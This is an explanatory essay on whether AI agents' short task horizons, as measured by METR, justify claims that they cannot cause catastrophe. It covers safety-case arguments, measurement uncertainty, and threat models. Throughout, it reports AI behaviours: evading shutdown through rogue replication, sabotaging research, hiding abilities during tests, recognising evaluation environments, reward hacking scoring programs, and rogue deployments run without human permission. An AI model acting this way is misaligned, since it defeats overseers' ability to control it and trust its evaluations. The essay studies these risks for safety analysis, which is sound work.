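# When short task horizons stop being a safety argument for AI agents

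## The argument that agents are safe because they work only for hours

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by using tools such as a web browser or a command line. The model chooses an action, software carries it out and returns the result, and the model chooses again, until it finishes or something stops it. Programmers and researchers now give agents whole tasks, and nobody checks every step. That raises the question of what an agent could do if it pursued a harmful goal, its own or a user's, and in particular whether it could cause a catastrophe, meaning thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage.

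The short-episode safety argument is that agents are safe because they can so far complete only hours' worth of work, while causing a catastrophe would take weeks or months. An episode is one uninterrupted run of an agent, from start to stop or reset.

"Hours" is ambiguous here, because people and agents work at different speeds. A task's human time is how long a skilled person needs for it, while clock time is how long the agent itself runs. For example, a November 2025 report by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, lists a program that tells someone when and where to go stargazing among tasks that would take an expert software engineer more than 20 hours. An agent that succeeded might deliver the program after, say, four hours of clock time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are usually several times faster than people on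 the tasks they complete, in large part because they take fewer actions and often write in one go what a programmer would write in several attempts. METR states the difficulty of its tasks in human time. Its best-known figure, the 50% time horizon, is the human time of tasks at which it expects an agent to succeed half the time.

### The premises

Written out step by step, the argument runs as follows.

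1. Causing the catastrophe takes a coherent project of at least a certain amount of human time, for instance three months.
2. Present agents cannot complete projects of that length.
3. Short pieces of work do not add up to a long one.
4. So present agents cannot cause the catastrophe.

Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise, and each of the three is open to some doubt.

Premise 1 is a claim about catastrophes, and its truth does not depend on whether agents exist. It must hold for every route to the catastrophe, so it fails if nine routes take a skilled person a year and a tenth takes three days. The word "coherent" also matters. METR does not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one without speaking to one another. Its example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes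 new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts.

On tests, agents have already passed the "only hours" of premise 2. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November. According to a press account of it relayed in Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Results from work inside OpenAI are more modest. The company's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed, on their own, 46% of research tasks worth two to four hours of human work and 35% of those worth four to eight, up from 23% and 13% in March. Naam's *The Most Important Charts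 in AI are Wrong* takes data of this kind as proof that benchmarks badly overstate the length of real task an agent can manage. Data from real work therefore support premise 2 better than test results do, but an agent that completes a third of day-long tasks is only unreliable at them, and the premise requires that it be unable to do them.

For the argument to work, premise 3 must mean that no arrangement of short episodes can complete a long project. It is easy to accept the premise because of a weaker claim, trivially true under METR's definition, that a thousand short successes are no evidence of one long one. But an agent might leave notes for the next run, or many agents might divide the work. A person might also keep the plan in her own head and hand out pieces of a few hours each. The argument is therefore much less reassuring about misuse by people than about agents that act alone.

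### A limit of ability or a limit of operation

The claim that agents work only for hours can mean that they fail at longer tasks, no matter how long they are allowed to run. It can also mean that developers stop or reset every run after, say, eight hours, even though the agents might be able to complete longer tasks.

How long an agent runs is a poor measure of its ability. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* recounts that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, said in late 2025 that Claude could work on its own for more than 30 hours and build an entire workplace chat application. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of its own successors.) Around the same time, METR put the 50% time horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, at 2 hours and 42 minutes. These numbers don't contradict each other, because they come from different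 companies' models and different tasks, and they measure different things. The 30 hours is how long Claude ran on one showcase project. The 2 hours and 42 minutes is how long humans need for tasks that the OpenAI model has a 50% chance of completing, estimated from a whole set of tests.

A limit of ability weakens as agents improve. If the horizon doubles, agents can take on projects twice as long, and premise 2 becomes correspondingly weaker. A limit of operation stays where the developer set it, because an eight-hour stop ends the run whether the agent is strong or weak. Growth in ability matters there only by changing how much work fits into a run. That amount depends on the speed ratio, which is how many times as fast as a person the agent works. In eight hours, an agent with a speed ratio of 3 can do work that would take a person 24 hours, and one with a ratio of 10 can do work that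 would take 80, provided that it can handle tasks of that length at all.

The limit of operation has a different weakness, which is that it binds only those who choose to keep it. Anyone who steals a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behavior, or downloads an openly released model can run it without a time limit. A developer can also lengthen its own runs whenever that is profitable.

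### Inability arguments and why they expire

The difference between the two limits matches a distinction that writers on AI safety already draw between kinds of argument, which goes back to *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024). A safety case is a structured rationale that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a given setting, and several British industries use them. For AI, Clymer and colleagues say the developer has to show that the probability of a catastrophe stays below a threshold, such as 0.1%, during the deployment window, the time for which the system is to operate before someone assesses it again.

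They sort the arguments that can go into such a case into four kinds, and explain them with the example of a robber and a diamond. In an inability argument, the robber is an infant who cannot yet walk, so the diamond is safe without a guard. In a control argument, he could steal it but is in jail. In a trustworthiness argument, he is free and able to steal it but firmly committed to obeying the law. In a deference argument, the owner relies on the word of a credible security manager, who represents an AI adviser with better judgement than human evaluators.

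The short-episode argument is an inability argument if agents fail at long tasks, but a control argument if developers cut runs short. A control argument needs support that an inability argument does not. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives a sample inability claim that a system is "not capable of causing serious harm, regardless of how it is modified or used", whereas its sample control argument has to add that nobody will steal the weights.

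Clymer and colleagues also describe how a developer would establish inability. A red team, a group playing the attacker, lists the strategies the system could use to cause the catastrophe if nothing restrained it. The team then designs proxy tasks, which are safe stand-ins chosen so that a system that fails them could not carry out the strategies either. The system must fail these tasks even after fine-tuning, which is extra training, for instance on human demonstrations. The developer must also argue that the fine-tuning brings out what the system can do, that the system will not gain the missing ability during the deployment window, and that the red team is about as good at finding strategies as real attackers or the system itself would be.

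The short-episode argument uses tasks of known human completion time as its proxy tasks, but they are indirect proxies. Clymer and colleagues give examples that resemble part of the feared act, such as finding a flaw in a login system for an AI that might break into a laboratory's servers. Twenty hours of ordinary programming need not resemble any part of an attack, so only premise 1 connects the test tasks to the catastrophe. Task length has the advantage of being a continuous scale, on which one can track over years how close agents are getting to a dangerous level.

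Inability arguments suited the first generation of safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses one in its sketch of a possible early case, but cautions that such a case might not be sufficient even for near-term systems. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) develops one for cyber risk. Clymer and colleagues rate tests of dangerous capabilities as potentially strong evidence that requires little or no new research, but as weak in scalability, their term for how far an argument still applies to very powerful systems. They reason that an AI that could automate half of all cognitive work could probably also do some of the dangerous things on the red team's list, such as earning money and copying itself across the internet. They expect developers to rely first on inability, then on control, then on trustworthiness, and finally on deference.

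The reason for this order is that an inability argument rests on a fact developers are working to change. Whatever makes an agent better at long commercial projects also weakens premise 2. An argument from good behaviour does not assume that the agent is weak, so growth in ability does not by itself make it false. It may still fail, and nobody can yet establish with confidence that an agent is trustworthy. Clymer and colleagues point out that agents will meet situations in deployment that no test covered, and that showing an advanced system is not merely pretending to be well-behaved will probably take fundamental research. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, add that a capable system might recognise a test and behave differently in it.

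### Safety margin and expiry date

Clymer and colleagues ask for a "margin of safety", meaning evidence that a system is far from having a dangerous ability, not just that it hasn't shown the ability so far. Time horizons can be used to measure that distance. The required horizon is the time horizon an agent would need to be able to carry out a given catastrophic task. The safety margin is the number of doublings between the present horizon and the required one. If agents have a horizon of 40 hours and the task requires 320, the margin is three doublings.

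Measuring the remaining margin in hours would mislead, because it can look comfortable when it is nearly gone. After two of those three doublings, agents would be at 160 hours, which seems only halfway, but just one doubling would remain.

The expiry date is when the projected horizon reaches the required horizon. METR reasoned similarly in its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, though over a fixed period. Under pessimistic assumptions, including that OpenAI might already be using similar models internally before release, it projected that the horizon of the company's models would reach 13 hours and 25 minutes by April 2026. It believed most other projections would stay under 20 hours, which it considered too short for the catastrophic risks it was examining. It therefore judged the risk of an AI takeover from such models to be very low for the next six months, unless a breakthrough or an especially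 large increase in computing power broke the trend.

How far to trust such a date depends partly on how well a measured horizon reflects real ability. Barnett and Thiergart argue that tests establish only a lower bound, since a model may fail because it was tested poorly. Their example is GPT-4 Turbo, which exploited 5% of the software flaws of one type in a benchmark. With better scaffolding (the software around the model), it exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them when given several. METR treated its projection as a rough upper bound, because agents had so far rarely done as well in real settings as on benchmarks. Both can be right, since better scaffolding can suddenly raise a horizon and messy real work can lower it. METR looked for such a rise in GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and did not find one. Two alternative scaffolds seemed to do worse than METR's own, and letting the model process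 more text helped only modestly beyond a certain point. This is decent evidence about that model but no guarantee about the next, so an expiry date is better read as the latest time to have a replacement for the argument in place than as a promise of safety until then.

A date is still useful because the safeguards that would replace this argument, such as securing weights against theft or monitoring everything agents do inside a company, take time to build. If they need nine months and the argument will hold for another twelve, work has to begin within three. Measurement also uses up some of that time, since METR estimates that a normal evaluation takes at least one to two weeks and often publishes the results much later. METR's method may also need replacing. In its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), METR expected that extending its approach to risk assessment would take considerable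 work as models rapidly became more capable.

Barnett and Thiergart call the intended interval between warning signs and dangerous abilities a "safety buffer". They say it may be shorter than the time between two evaluations, or the dangerous ability may arrive without any warning sign. Anthropic's experience shows that it can also be hard to notice a threshold in time. The company planned to have monitoring of its internal AI development and specific protections against theft in place by the time its AI made two years of progress possible in one. Rodriguez reports that in August 2026 Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached that point. METR then spent 11 weeks with the company's internal data and estimated that, as of October, progress was about twice as fast as a year before, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI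 in 2027*, quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who read the findings as a sign that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. The estimate is uncertain, and the threshold concerns the speed of research rather than the length of tasks, but a company that waits for a clear measurement before it builds its safeguards may build them too late.

How long this argument holds depends on the gap between agents' present time horizon and the horizon a dangerous task requires. As long as the trend continues, the doubling time can be used to estimate how many months it will take to close that gap. The estimate also depends on the success rate at which an agent counts as dangerous, and on how messy real work is, with unclear goals, other people, mistakes that have serious consequences and no automatic score. How much protection a limit on clock time adds depends on how fast agents work compared with humans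 and on whether many short episodes can be combined.

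## How task horizons are measured, and where they stand

To count the doublings that remain, we need to know the length of the tasks that agents can complete today. In 2023 Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, suggested in *Clarifying and predicting AGI* that AI systems could be graded by how much time people get for the same task. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that does most intellectual work at least as well as people.) A "one-hour AGI" would beat most experts at most cognitive tasks if each expert had an hour. Ngo didn't provide tests, but Kwa and colleagues at METR did in March 2025, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They also set a lower bar, because agents need to succeed only half the time, only on software tasks, and without having to beat experts.

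### From timed tasks to a horizon

METR starts with a set of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, they come from three collections: SWAA, small tasks that involve operating computer software; HCAST, harder and more varied programming tasks; and RE-Bench, engineering tasks from machine learning research. Each task has written instructions and a program that scores the result. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) gives "implement this function" and "train this classifier" as typical instructions.

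METR then times people doing the tasks, with about four attempts at a typical task. According to METR, these people are professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, and they generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. METR discards the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which for two attempts is the square root of the product of their times. If one programmer needs two hours and another needs eight, the task's human time is four hours, whereas the ordinary average would be five. A single very slow attempt therefore counts for less. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR had no valid timings for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's figure instead.

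To test an agent, METR first tries out scaffolds on a small practice set and fixes failures unrelated to ability. It then runs the agent on the main set, with limits on time and on the amount of text the agent may process. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the typical number of runs per task as eight, while METR's description of its current procedure gives six. Each run counts as a pass or a fail.

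METR then fits a curve to each agent's passes and fails:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · log₂(t)

Here t is the human time of a task and p is the probability that the agent completes it. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success (the log-odds), which is zero when success and failure are equally likely. On the right, α sets the agent's general level of success, and β is how much the log-odds fall each time t doubles. Logistic regression finds the α and β that best fit the observed results. It gives less weight to each task from a large family, because twenty variants of one task are less informative than twenty unrelated tasks. The right side is zero when log₂(t) = α/β, so the 50% time horizon is 2 to the power α/β.

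Suppose t is in hours and the fit gives α = 1.4 and β = 0.7. Then α/β is 2, and the horizon is 2² = 4 hours. On a one-hour task the log-odds are 1.4, or a success probability of 80%. The curve gives 67% at two hours, 50% at four, 33% at eight and 20% at sixteen.

The horizon is thus a point on a curve fitted to all the results. It isn't the longest task the agent has completed, though Epoch AI's summary describes it that way at one point. The hypothetical agent above would still complete one in five sixteen-hour runs.

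A 50% success rate at a given task length is an average across tasks, and an agent's chance on any one task can be much higher or lower. METR gives the example of GPT-5 on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, a range around its horizon at the time. It completed about a third of these tasks on every run, failed another third on every run, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across the whole data set. When one AI attempted the same task several times, the attempts either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent and had the fitted probabilities. An agent can therefore be fully dependable at particular tasks whose length equals or exceeds its horizon. This is a problem for the short-episode argument, which concerns particular dangerous tasks rather than the average task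 of a given length.

### Task sets and current values

METR's original task set had 170 tasks. TH1.1, which METR introduced in January 2026, has 228. METR added 73 tasks. It also removed 15 and updated 53, generally because a description was confusing, a scorer contained errors or a task was easy to cheat on. The number of tasks that are eight hours or longer rose from 14 to 31.

The estimated horizons of older models also changed, although the models themselves had not. GPT-5's rose 55%, from 2 hours 18 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes, while that of the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. METR also switched testing software, but this explains only a small part of the difference. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. Because a horizon depends on the tasks used to measure it, figures from different task sets shouldn't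 be plotted on the same trend line.

Horizon figures also differ depending on whether they predate 3 March 2026, when METR fixed a mistake in its regularization, a term in the fitting procedure that discourages extreme parameter values. The fix lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 14.5 hours. After the correction, Cotra (2026) gave a figure of about 12 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, and Marcus discusses its result of about 16 hours in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*.

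| Model | Task set | March 2026 correction | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | TH1.1 | before | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | TH1.1 | before | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | TH1.1 | after | about 12 h | 5.3 to 66 h | Cotra |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | TH1.1 | after | about 16 h or more | at the limit of the task set | Marcus |
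| GPT-6 Astra | TH2 | after | about a working week | rounded press figure, no interval | Faisal |

The values for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 would be somewhat lower after the correction. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, April 2026) rounds GPT-5's horizon to three hours. METR calculates the intervals by bootstrapping, in which it repeatedly draws a random sample of task families, tasks and runs from its own data and recalculates the horizon each time. The intervals show how much the result depends on which tasks were in the set, but they don't cover errors in the human completion times.

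### Why the present level is so uncertain

To find the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, METR needs some tasks that the agent mostly completes and some that it mostly fails. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks behind the original horizons mostly took contractors eight hours or less. The 31 long tasks in TH1.1 helped for a while. On the old set, the upper end of the interval around Opus 4.5's estimated horizon was 4.4 times the estimate. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported that METR considered that upper end, more than 20 hours, likely to be noise. On TH1.1 the ratio fell to 2.3. Then Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest problems in the set, and the ratio rose to 5.5.

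Lee quotes David Rein of METR on such results: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it". Cotra doesn't take the 12 hours literally either. She points out that there are far fewer very long tasks than medium ones, and that the times given for people to complete them are more often guesses. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

The interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, a factor of 12, or more than three and a half doublings. Someone showing that AI is making progress can use the middle of the interval, but someone arguing that agents are too weak to be dangerous has to use the top, since the evidence doesn't exclude 66 hours. Using the top makes the safety margin about two and a half doublings smaller than it would be with the headline figure.

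Mythos reached the ceiling of METR's task set. When METR added the model on 8 May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Marcus objects that the set is exhausted only at the 50% level, and that anyone who demanded 80% or 95% success would find plenty of room left. Agents do still fail many runs, but METR doesn't measure its 80% horizon separately. It reads the figure off the same two-parameter curve as the 50% horizon. METR acknowledges in *Time horizon limitations* (2026) that better results on the hardest tasks can lower an agent's 80% horizon, because the two ends of the curve can't be adjusted independently. Requiring a higher success rate therefore doesn't solve the shortage of long tasks. METR would prefer a more flexible curve, but it wanted a method that people could easily understand and had treated the 80% figure as something of an afterthought.

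A small set is also easier to game. Shashwat Goel's *How to game the METR plot* (2025) counts only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range that covered the horizons of the best models in 2025. Since the topic of each task was public, a company could raise its model's score by training on similar problems, possibly without meaning to. A commenter replied by pointing to six years of growth and similar trends in other data sets. That is a fair defence of the trend, but it does little to support the horizon measured for any one model, which a safety argument has to start from.

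Cheating has an even larger effect. An agent can sometimes pass a task without doing it, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. Researchers call this reward hacking. METR searches for such runs with language models, with keywords and by hand, and several people review the suspicious ones before it settles the scores. It is less clear how to score a run that cheated. In June 2026, METR's results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the cheating runs.

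These figures differ by a factor of about 25, and neither extreme is simply correct. Counting a cheating run as a pass credits the agent with work it didn't do, while counting it as a fail assumes the agent couldn't have done the work honestly, which nobody has shown. Leaving these runs out could also bias the estimate, because agents may cheat most on the tasks they find hardest, and the remaining sample would then be too easy. For a safety argument, counting them as fails is the lenient choice, because it produces the lowest estimate of what the agent can do, even though getting around a scoring program shows some skill at getting around controls.

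### What the November update added

METR's November update added a new task set, TH2. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, TH2 includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original set, and more open-ended ones. Models did worse on tasks that called for judgement. A working week is about 40 hours, two and a half times the length at which TH1.1 values became unreliable, so if the press figure for GPT-6 Astra is roughly right, the longer tasks raised the ceiling on measurable horizons.

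It is less clear how reliable the new values are. Longer tasks cost more to time, and human timings were already scarcest for the longest tasks in TH1.1. The title of Kinniment and colleagues' update ends with the statement that capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

Some evidence that agents can do longer tasks comes from outside the horizon measurements. MirrorCode, a benchmark by METR and Epoch AI, tests whether agents can recreate a complex program in another programming language without seeing its source code. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) states that current agents can complete some of these tasks that would take people weeks. This work is unusual because the goal is fixed in every detail from the start, so success at it doesn't imply a general horizon of weeks. But it does show that agents can complete some long, coherent projects. METR expects horizons to range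 over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. If a catastrophic project resembled the tasks agents are best at, they would be able to carry it out long before their average horizon suggested.

### Errors in the human times

The discussion so far takes the human times as given. METR's curve treats each one as an exact number, even if it comes from two attempts or an estimate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong on 29 November, ErnestScribbler (2026) let the times vary within their uncertainty. This widened the intervals around the horizons by 14%, a small effect compared with the problems above.

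Random errors partly cancel out over many tasks, but systematic errors don't. If METR's human times were all too high or all too low by the typical spread in how fast people work, the horizons would move in the same direction by a factor of 2.3, or about 1.2 doublings. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation ErnestScribbler tried, because an error that stretches all tasks equally shifts the whole trend up or down without changing its slope.

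METR discards failed human attempts, which is a likely source of such an error. Suppose four programmers attempt a task. Two finish, in three and five hours, and two give up after eight. METR's rule gives a human time of just under four hours, even though half the group failed to finish in eight. Counting failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%, or roughly a third to just over half of a doubling. If that adjustment is right, the published figures understate how close agents are to being able to do dangerous tasks.

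*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* prefers comparing agents with METR's imperfect human results to using a fixed 50% success rate, since people don't complete every long task either. This has some merit, because if only half of skilled people finish a task, an agent that finishes it half the time already does as well as they do. But whether the comparison is right depends on why people failed. The essay notes that METR has played down its human success rates because participants had weak incentives to complete long tasks. A contractor who quits because the pay is too low hasn't shown that the task takes longer than METR's figure.

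METR, by contrast, believes its human times are probably longer than an expert would need in everyday work, because its contractors start each task without context, while an employee already knows the code and the project's history. It recommends thinking of a two-hour task as what a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours. If an estimate of the horizon required for an attack is based on how long it would take people who know the target system well, it must be converted before it can be compared with METR's measurements.

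Witkin's *Against the METR graph* goes further, arguing that the benchmark tells us almost nothing about whether AI will transform work or endanger people, partly because METR took its timings from a very small and biased sample of its peers. METR describes its contractors as skilled professionals, most of whom attended one of the world's top 100 universities. That answers doubts about their competence but not about how representative they are. Based on the reanalysis, an unrepresentative sample could plausibly shift the level of the measured horizons by a factor of about two. That is a serious error when forecasting a date, but it is far from making the measurement meaningless.

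It remains untested whether METR tended to give its harder tasks to its more skilled people. If it did, the human completion times for long tasks would be too short relative to those for short tasks, and the true trend would be steeper than the measured one. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check.

### Whether human time is a good scale of difficulty

Even with perfect timings, METR's formula would still depend on the assumption that a task gets harder for an AI by the same amount each time its human time doubles, whether from two minutes to four or from ten hours to twenty. UC Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 AIs. They used item-response theory, a technique from educational testing that estimates how hard each question is and how able each candidate is from the pattern of right and wrong answers. They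 then used a flexible curve instead of a straight line to relate a task's human time to its difficulty for AIs.

Over most of the range, the line was close to straight, and human time predicted difficulty well. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, however, it was nearly flat, so half-hour tasks were barely harder for AIs than tasks of a few minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

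Nguyen and Fithian checked their curves on tasks held back from the fit. On average, the curves predicted success better than the straight-line version on all twelve measures. Most of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, the GPT-4 generation. The results for most individual models were too noisy to be conclusive. For the strongest models, the old and new curves nearly coincide, so the reanalysis gives no reason to revise the figures in the table.

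It does suggest reading METR's horizons less literally. The same statistical model yields a general ability score for each AI. When Nguyen and Fithian rescaled these scores to minutes, the scores matched METR's horizons almost exactly, and more closely than the researchers' own corrected horizons did. METR's number may be a good measure of overall ability on the task set, expressed in minutes, but may not be quite the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time. This doesn't matter for ranking models, but it weakens the short-episode argument, which relies on the literal reading that agents fail at tasks of a certain length.

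METR had considered some of these objections. In its note on modelling assumptions, it discusses letting a task's difficulty for AIs differ from the time the task takes humans, and judges it relatively unlikely that this would move results outside the existing intervals. Nguyen and Fithian's results are consistent with this for the strongest models. But the intervals span a factor of 12, so an estimate could be far off and still fall within them, and this conclusion applies only to tasks of the lengths METR had tested.

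The scale matters most beyond those lengths. The longest tasks took about 30 hours when Nguyen and Fithian wrote, and they see no reason in advance why the nearly straight line should continue. Gregory Lewis argues more generally in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026) that no measure of AI capability has units of constant size, as degrees Celsius do for heat. If three-month tasks are hardly more difficult than week-long ones, agents that can do the week-long tasks will soon do the three-month ones, and a margin of three or four doublings could vanish with one or two new models. If difficulty rises more steeply, for instance because long projects need a kind of planning that short ones don't, the same margin could last for years.

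## How long a task a catastrophe would need

Nobody can time a person causing a catastrophe the way METR can time a programmer writing a stargazing program, so any estimate of the required horizon is a judgement. Published estimates differ by a factor of about a hundred.

Some of that spread reflects real differences between threats. The required horizon depends on the longest stretch of work in which each step relies on earlier ones, and this can be much shorter than the whole project. Suppose a project takes 2,000 hours of skilled work, about a year for one person. If it splits into fifty separate 40-hour jobs, an agent with a 40-hour horizon can be expected to finish about half of them on the first try. If every step builds on what the earlier ones revealed, the required horizon is closer to the full 2,000 hours. Breaking into one small computer network requires only a short stretch of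 dependent work, while running an AI company's research without human researchers probably requires a long one.

### METR's assessment of GPT-5

In August 2025 METR compared GPT-5's measured task horizon with three particular threats, in a three-week evaluation that OpenAI summarised in the model's system card, its report on the model's tests and risks. The first threat was that GPT-5 might speed up AI researchers more than tenfold. The second was that it might be capable of "rogue replication", which means acquiring and keeping the resources to run independently of humans, and evading shutdown. The third was that it might sabotage AI development from inside the laboratory, or mislead researchers about what it can do. METR tentatively judged all three unlikely.

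The system card gives no task length in hours for any of these threats. METR instead started from GPT-5's measured 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 15 minutes (95% interval 65 minutes to 4.5 hours) and judged that abilities of this order were "far from sufficient" for any of the three.

A short horizon is reassuring only if the model was trying to do well, so METR also looked for signs that GPT-5 was hiding its abilities. A monitoring model read the reasoning in 789 runs and found no clear evidence of this, though human reviewers noticed that GPT-5 sometimes reasoned about being tested, and in one run it correctly identified the test environment. METR believed a sufficiently capable model could deliberately undermine such an evaluation, but that current models were far from able to do so consistently without being detected. METR also took OpenAI's word for the claims in an "assurance checklist",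 including that OpenAI had not artificially suppressed the relevant abilities and knew of no technique that would drastically improve performance.

METR described the margin in models instead of hours, saying its conclusions would probably hold through one more improvement as large as the one from o3, OpenAI's previous reasoning model, to GPT-5. METR had put o3's horizon at 1 hour 30 minutes, so that improvement was a factor of 1.5. Another one would bring the horizon to just under 3 hours 25 minutes. That is a small margin for a model supposedly far from dangerous, and the upper end of the interval for GPT-5's horizon is already above that.

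METR wanted a margin because these threats can arise before a model is released. An agent can sabotage research while only the company's staff are using it, and thieves can steal the weights. METR pointed out that if it had found a serious risk, the best time to act would already have passed. For these threats, the required horizon should be compared with that of the strongest model inside a company, which outsiders usually can't test.

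The only figure in hours comes from METR's later report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which gives a 20-hour level for tenfold research acceleration and rogue replication. That is a little over three doublings from GPT-5's 2 hours 15 minutes. The 20-hour level is a floor, and METR didn't specify how far above it the danger begins. If the press figure for GPT-6 Astra is roughly right, agents have now passed 20 hours. The comparison is rough because METR chose that level while using its older task set. Raising it by the 55% that GPT-5 gained on the newer TH1.1 gives 31 hours, which is still less than a working week. METR's 20-hour judgement can no longer be used to argue that present agents are safe, though passing that level doesn't make them dangerous.

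### Why the three threats need different horizons

METR sets a high bar for research automation because people have to check what agents produce. If reviewing and correcting an agent's code takes a fraction r of the time needed to write it by hand, even an agent that writes instantly can speed up the work by at most a factor of 1/r. A tenfold speed-up therefore requires r to be 10% or less. METR believes r is higher than that in at least some areas, so a tenfold speed-up would require agents that do nearly all the engineering with minimal oversight. The horizon required for this threat therefore depends largely on reliability. METR expected that agents with a 20-hour horizon would still fail more than a fifth of day-long tasks unless their robustness improved significantly, so people would still have to check their work.

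Two later observations give a rough idea of how horizons relate to research speed. In early 2025, when the best agents had horizons of around an hour, METR ran a randomised trial in which experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when allowed to use AI tools. METR estimated that the pace of progress at Anthropic had doubled by the time horizons were near a working week, and according to Mowshowitz, METR thinks AI's contribution to research probably explains most of the acceleration. Doubling is well short of the tenfold bar, but that bar is about how fast researchers work, while METR's estimate is about how fast AI capabilities improve. Progress also depends on experiments that take computing power and time, so researchers could be working several times faster while progress only doubles. This is weak evidence that automating research takes a horizon of more than a week,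 and it doesn't show how much more.

Rogue replication is hard for a different reason. An agent that lives off its own resources has to get past fraud-prevention teams and law enforcement. METR expects this to require much more complex operations than those in its tests, carried out much more reliably. A mistake on a programming test usually wastes a few minutes and requires another attempt, but a mistake that alerts a bank can end the whole operation. So two projects that each take a skilled person 40 hours can differ greatly in difficulty.

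For sabotage, task length is an even poorer guide. If a company asks an agent to write part of a training program, inserting a subtle flaw need not take much longer than writing the program correctly. The hard part is choosing a flaw that matters and that nobody notices. METR left general sabotage out of its November 2025 assessment, explaining that it had found it hard to decide which kinds should count and that a convincing assessment might need much closer cooperation with the developer. A short-episode argument can't leave sabotage out, because premise 1 covers every route.

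METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) again assessed dangers inside companies, this time without a threshold in hours. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR asked whether agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that agents plausibly could start small rogue deployments but lacked the means to make them highly robust. It expected the robustness of such deployments to increase substantially within months.

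The strongest models at the time had horizons of roughly 12 to 16 hours, based on Claude Opus 4.6 and the early version of Claude Mythos Preview. If METR is right, a small rogue deployment may require a horizon no longer than that. These horizons are only about two doublings beyond that of GPT-5, which METR had cleared of both replication and sabotage risks seven months earlier. The two findings are consistent because a small deployment that staff can shut down is not a catastrophe. But a safety argument based only on the horizon needed for a catastrophe doesn't cover the smaller steps that might lead to one.

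The companies also had some influence over what METR could publish. Any of them could have silently left the exercise before approving the release of its information, and they could redact or anonymise private details. METR acknowledges that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. This gives some reason to suspect the published picture is a little too favourable.

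### A year of work as a lower bound

The AI safety researcher Nikola Jurkovic proposed a much higher threshold in 2025. He asked how large a breakthrough would make AI catastrophically dangerous within six months. He defined a catastrophe as 100 million deaths or something worse, caused by AI systems acting on their own, excluding misuse by people.

He believes causing such an event would take many decades or even centuries of skilled human labour. To be cautious, he assumed a lower bound of one year of work, or 2,000 hours. The best agents at the time had horizons of about two hours, which is short by a factor of 1,000, or almost exactly ten doublings. At one doubling every six months, closing that gap would take five years. Closing it in six months would require a doubling about every two and a half weeks.

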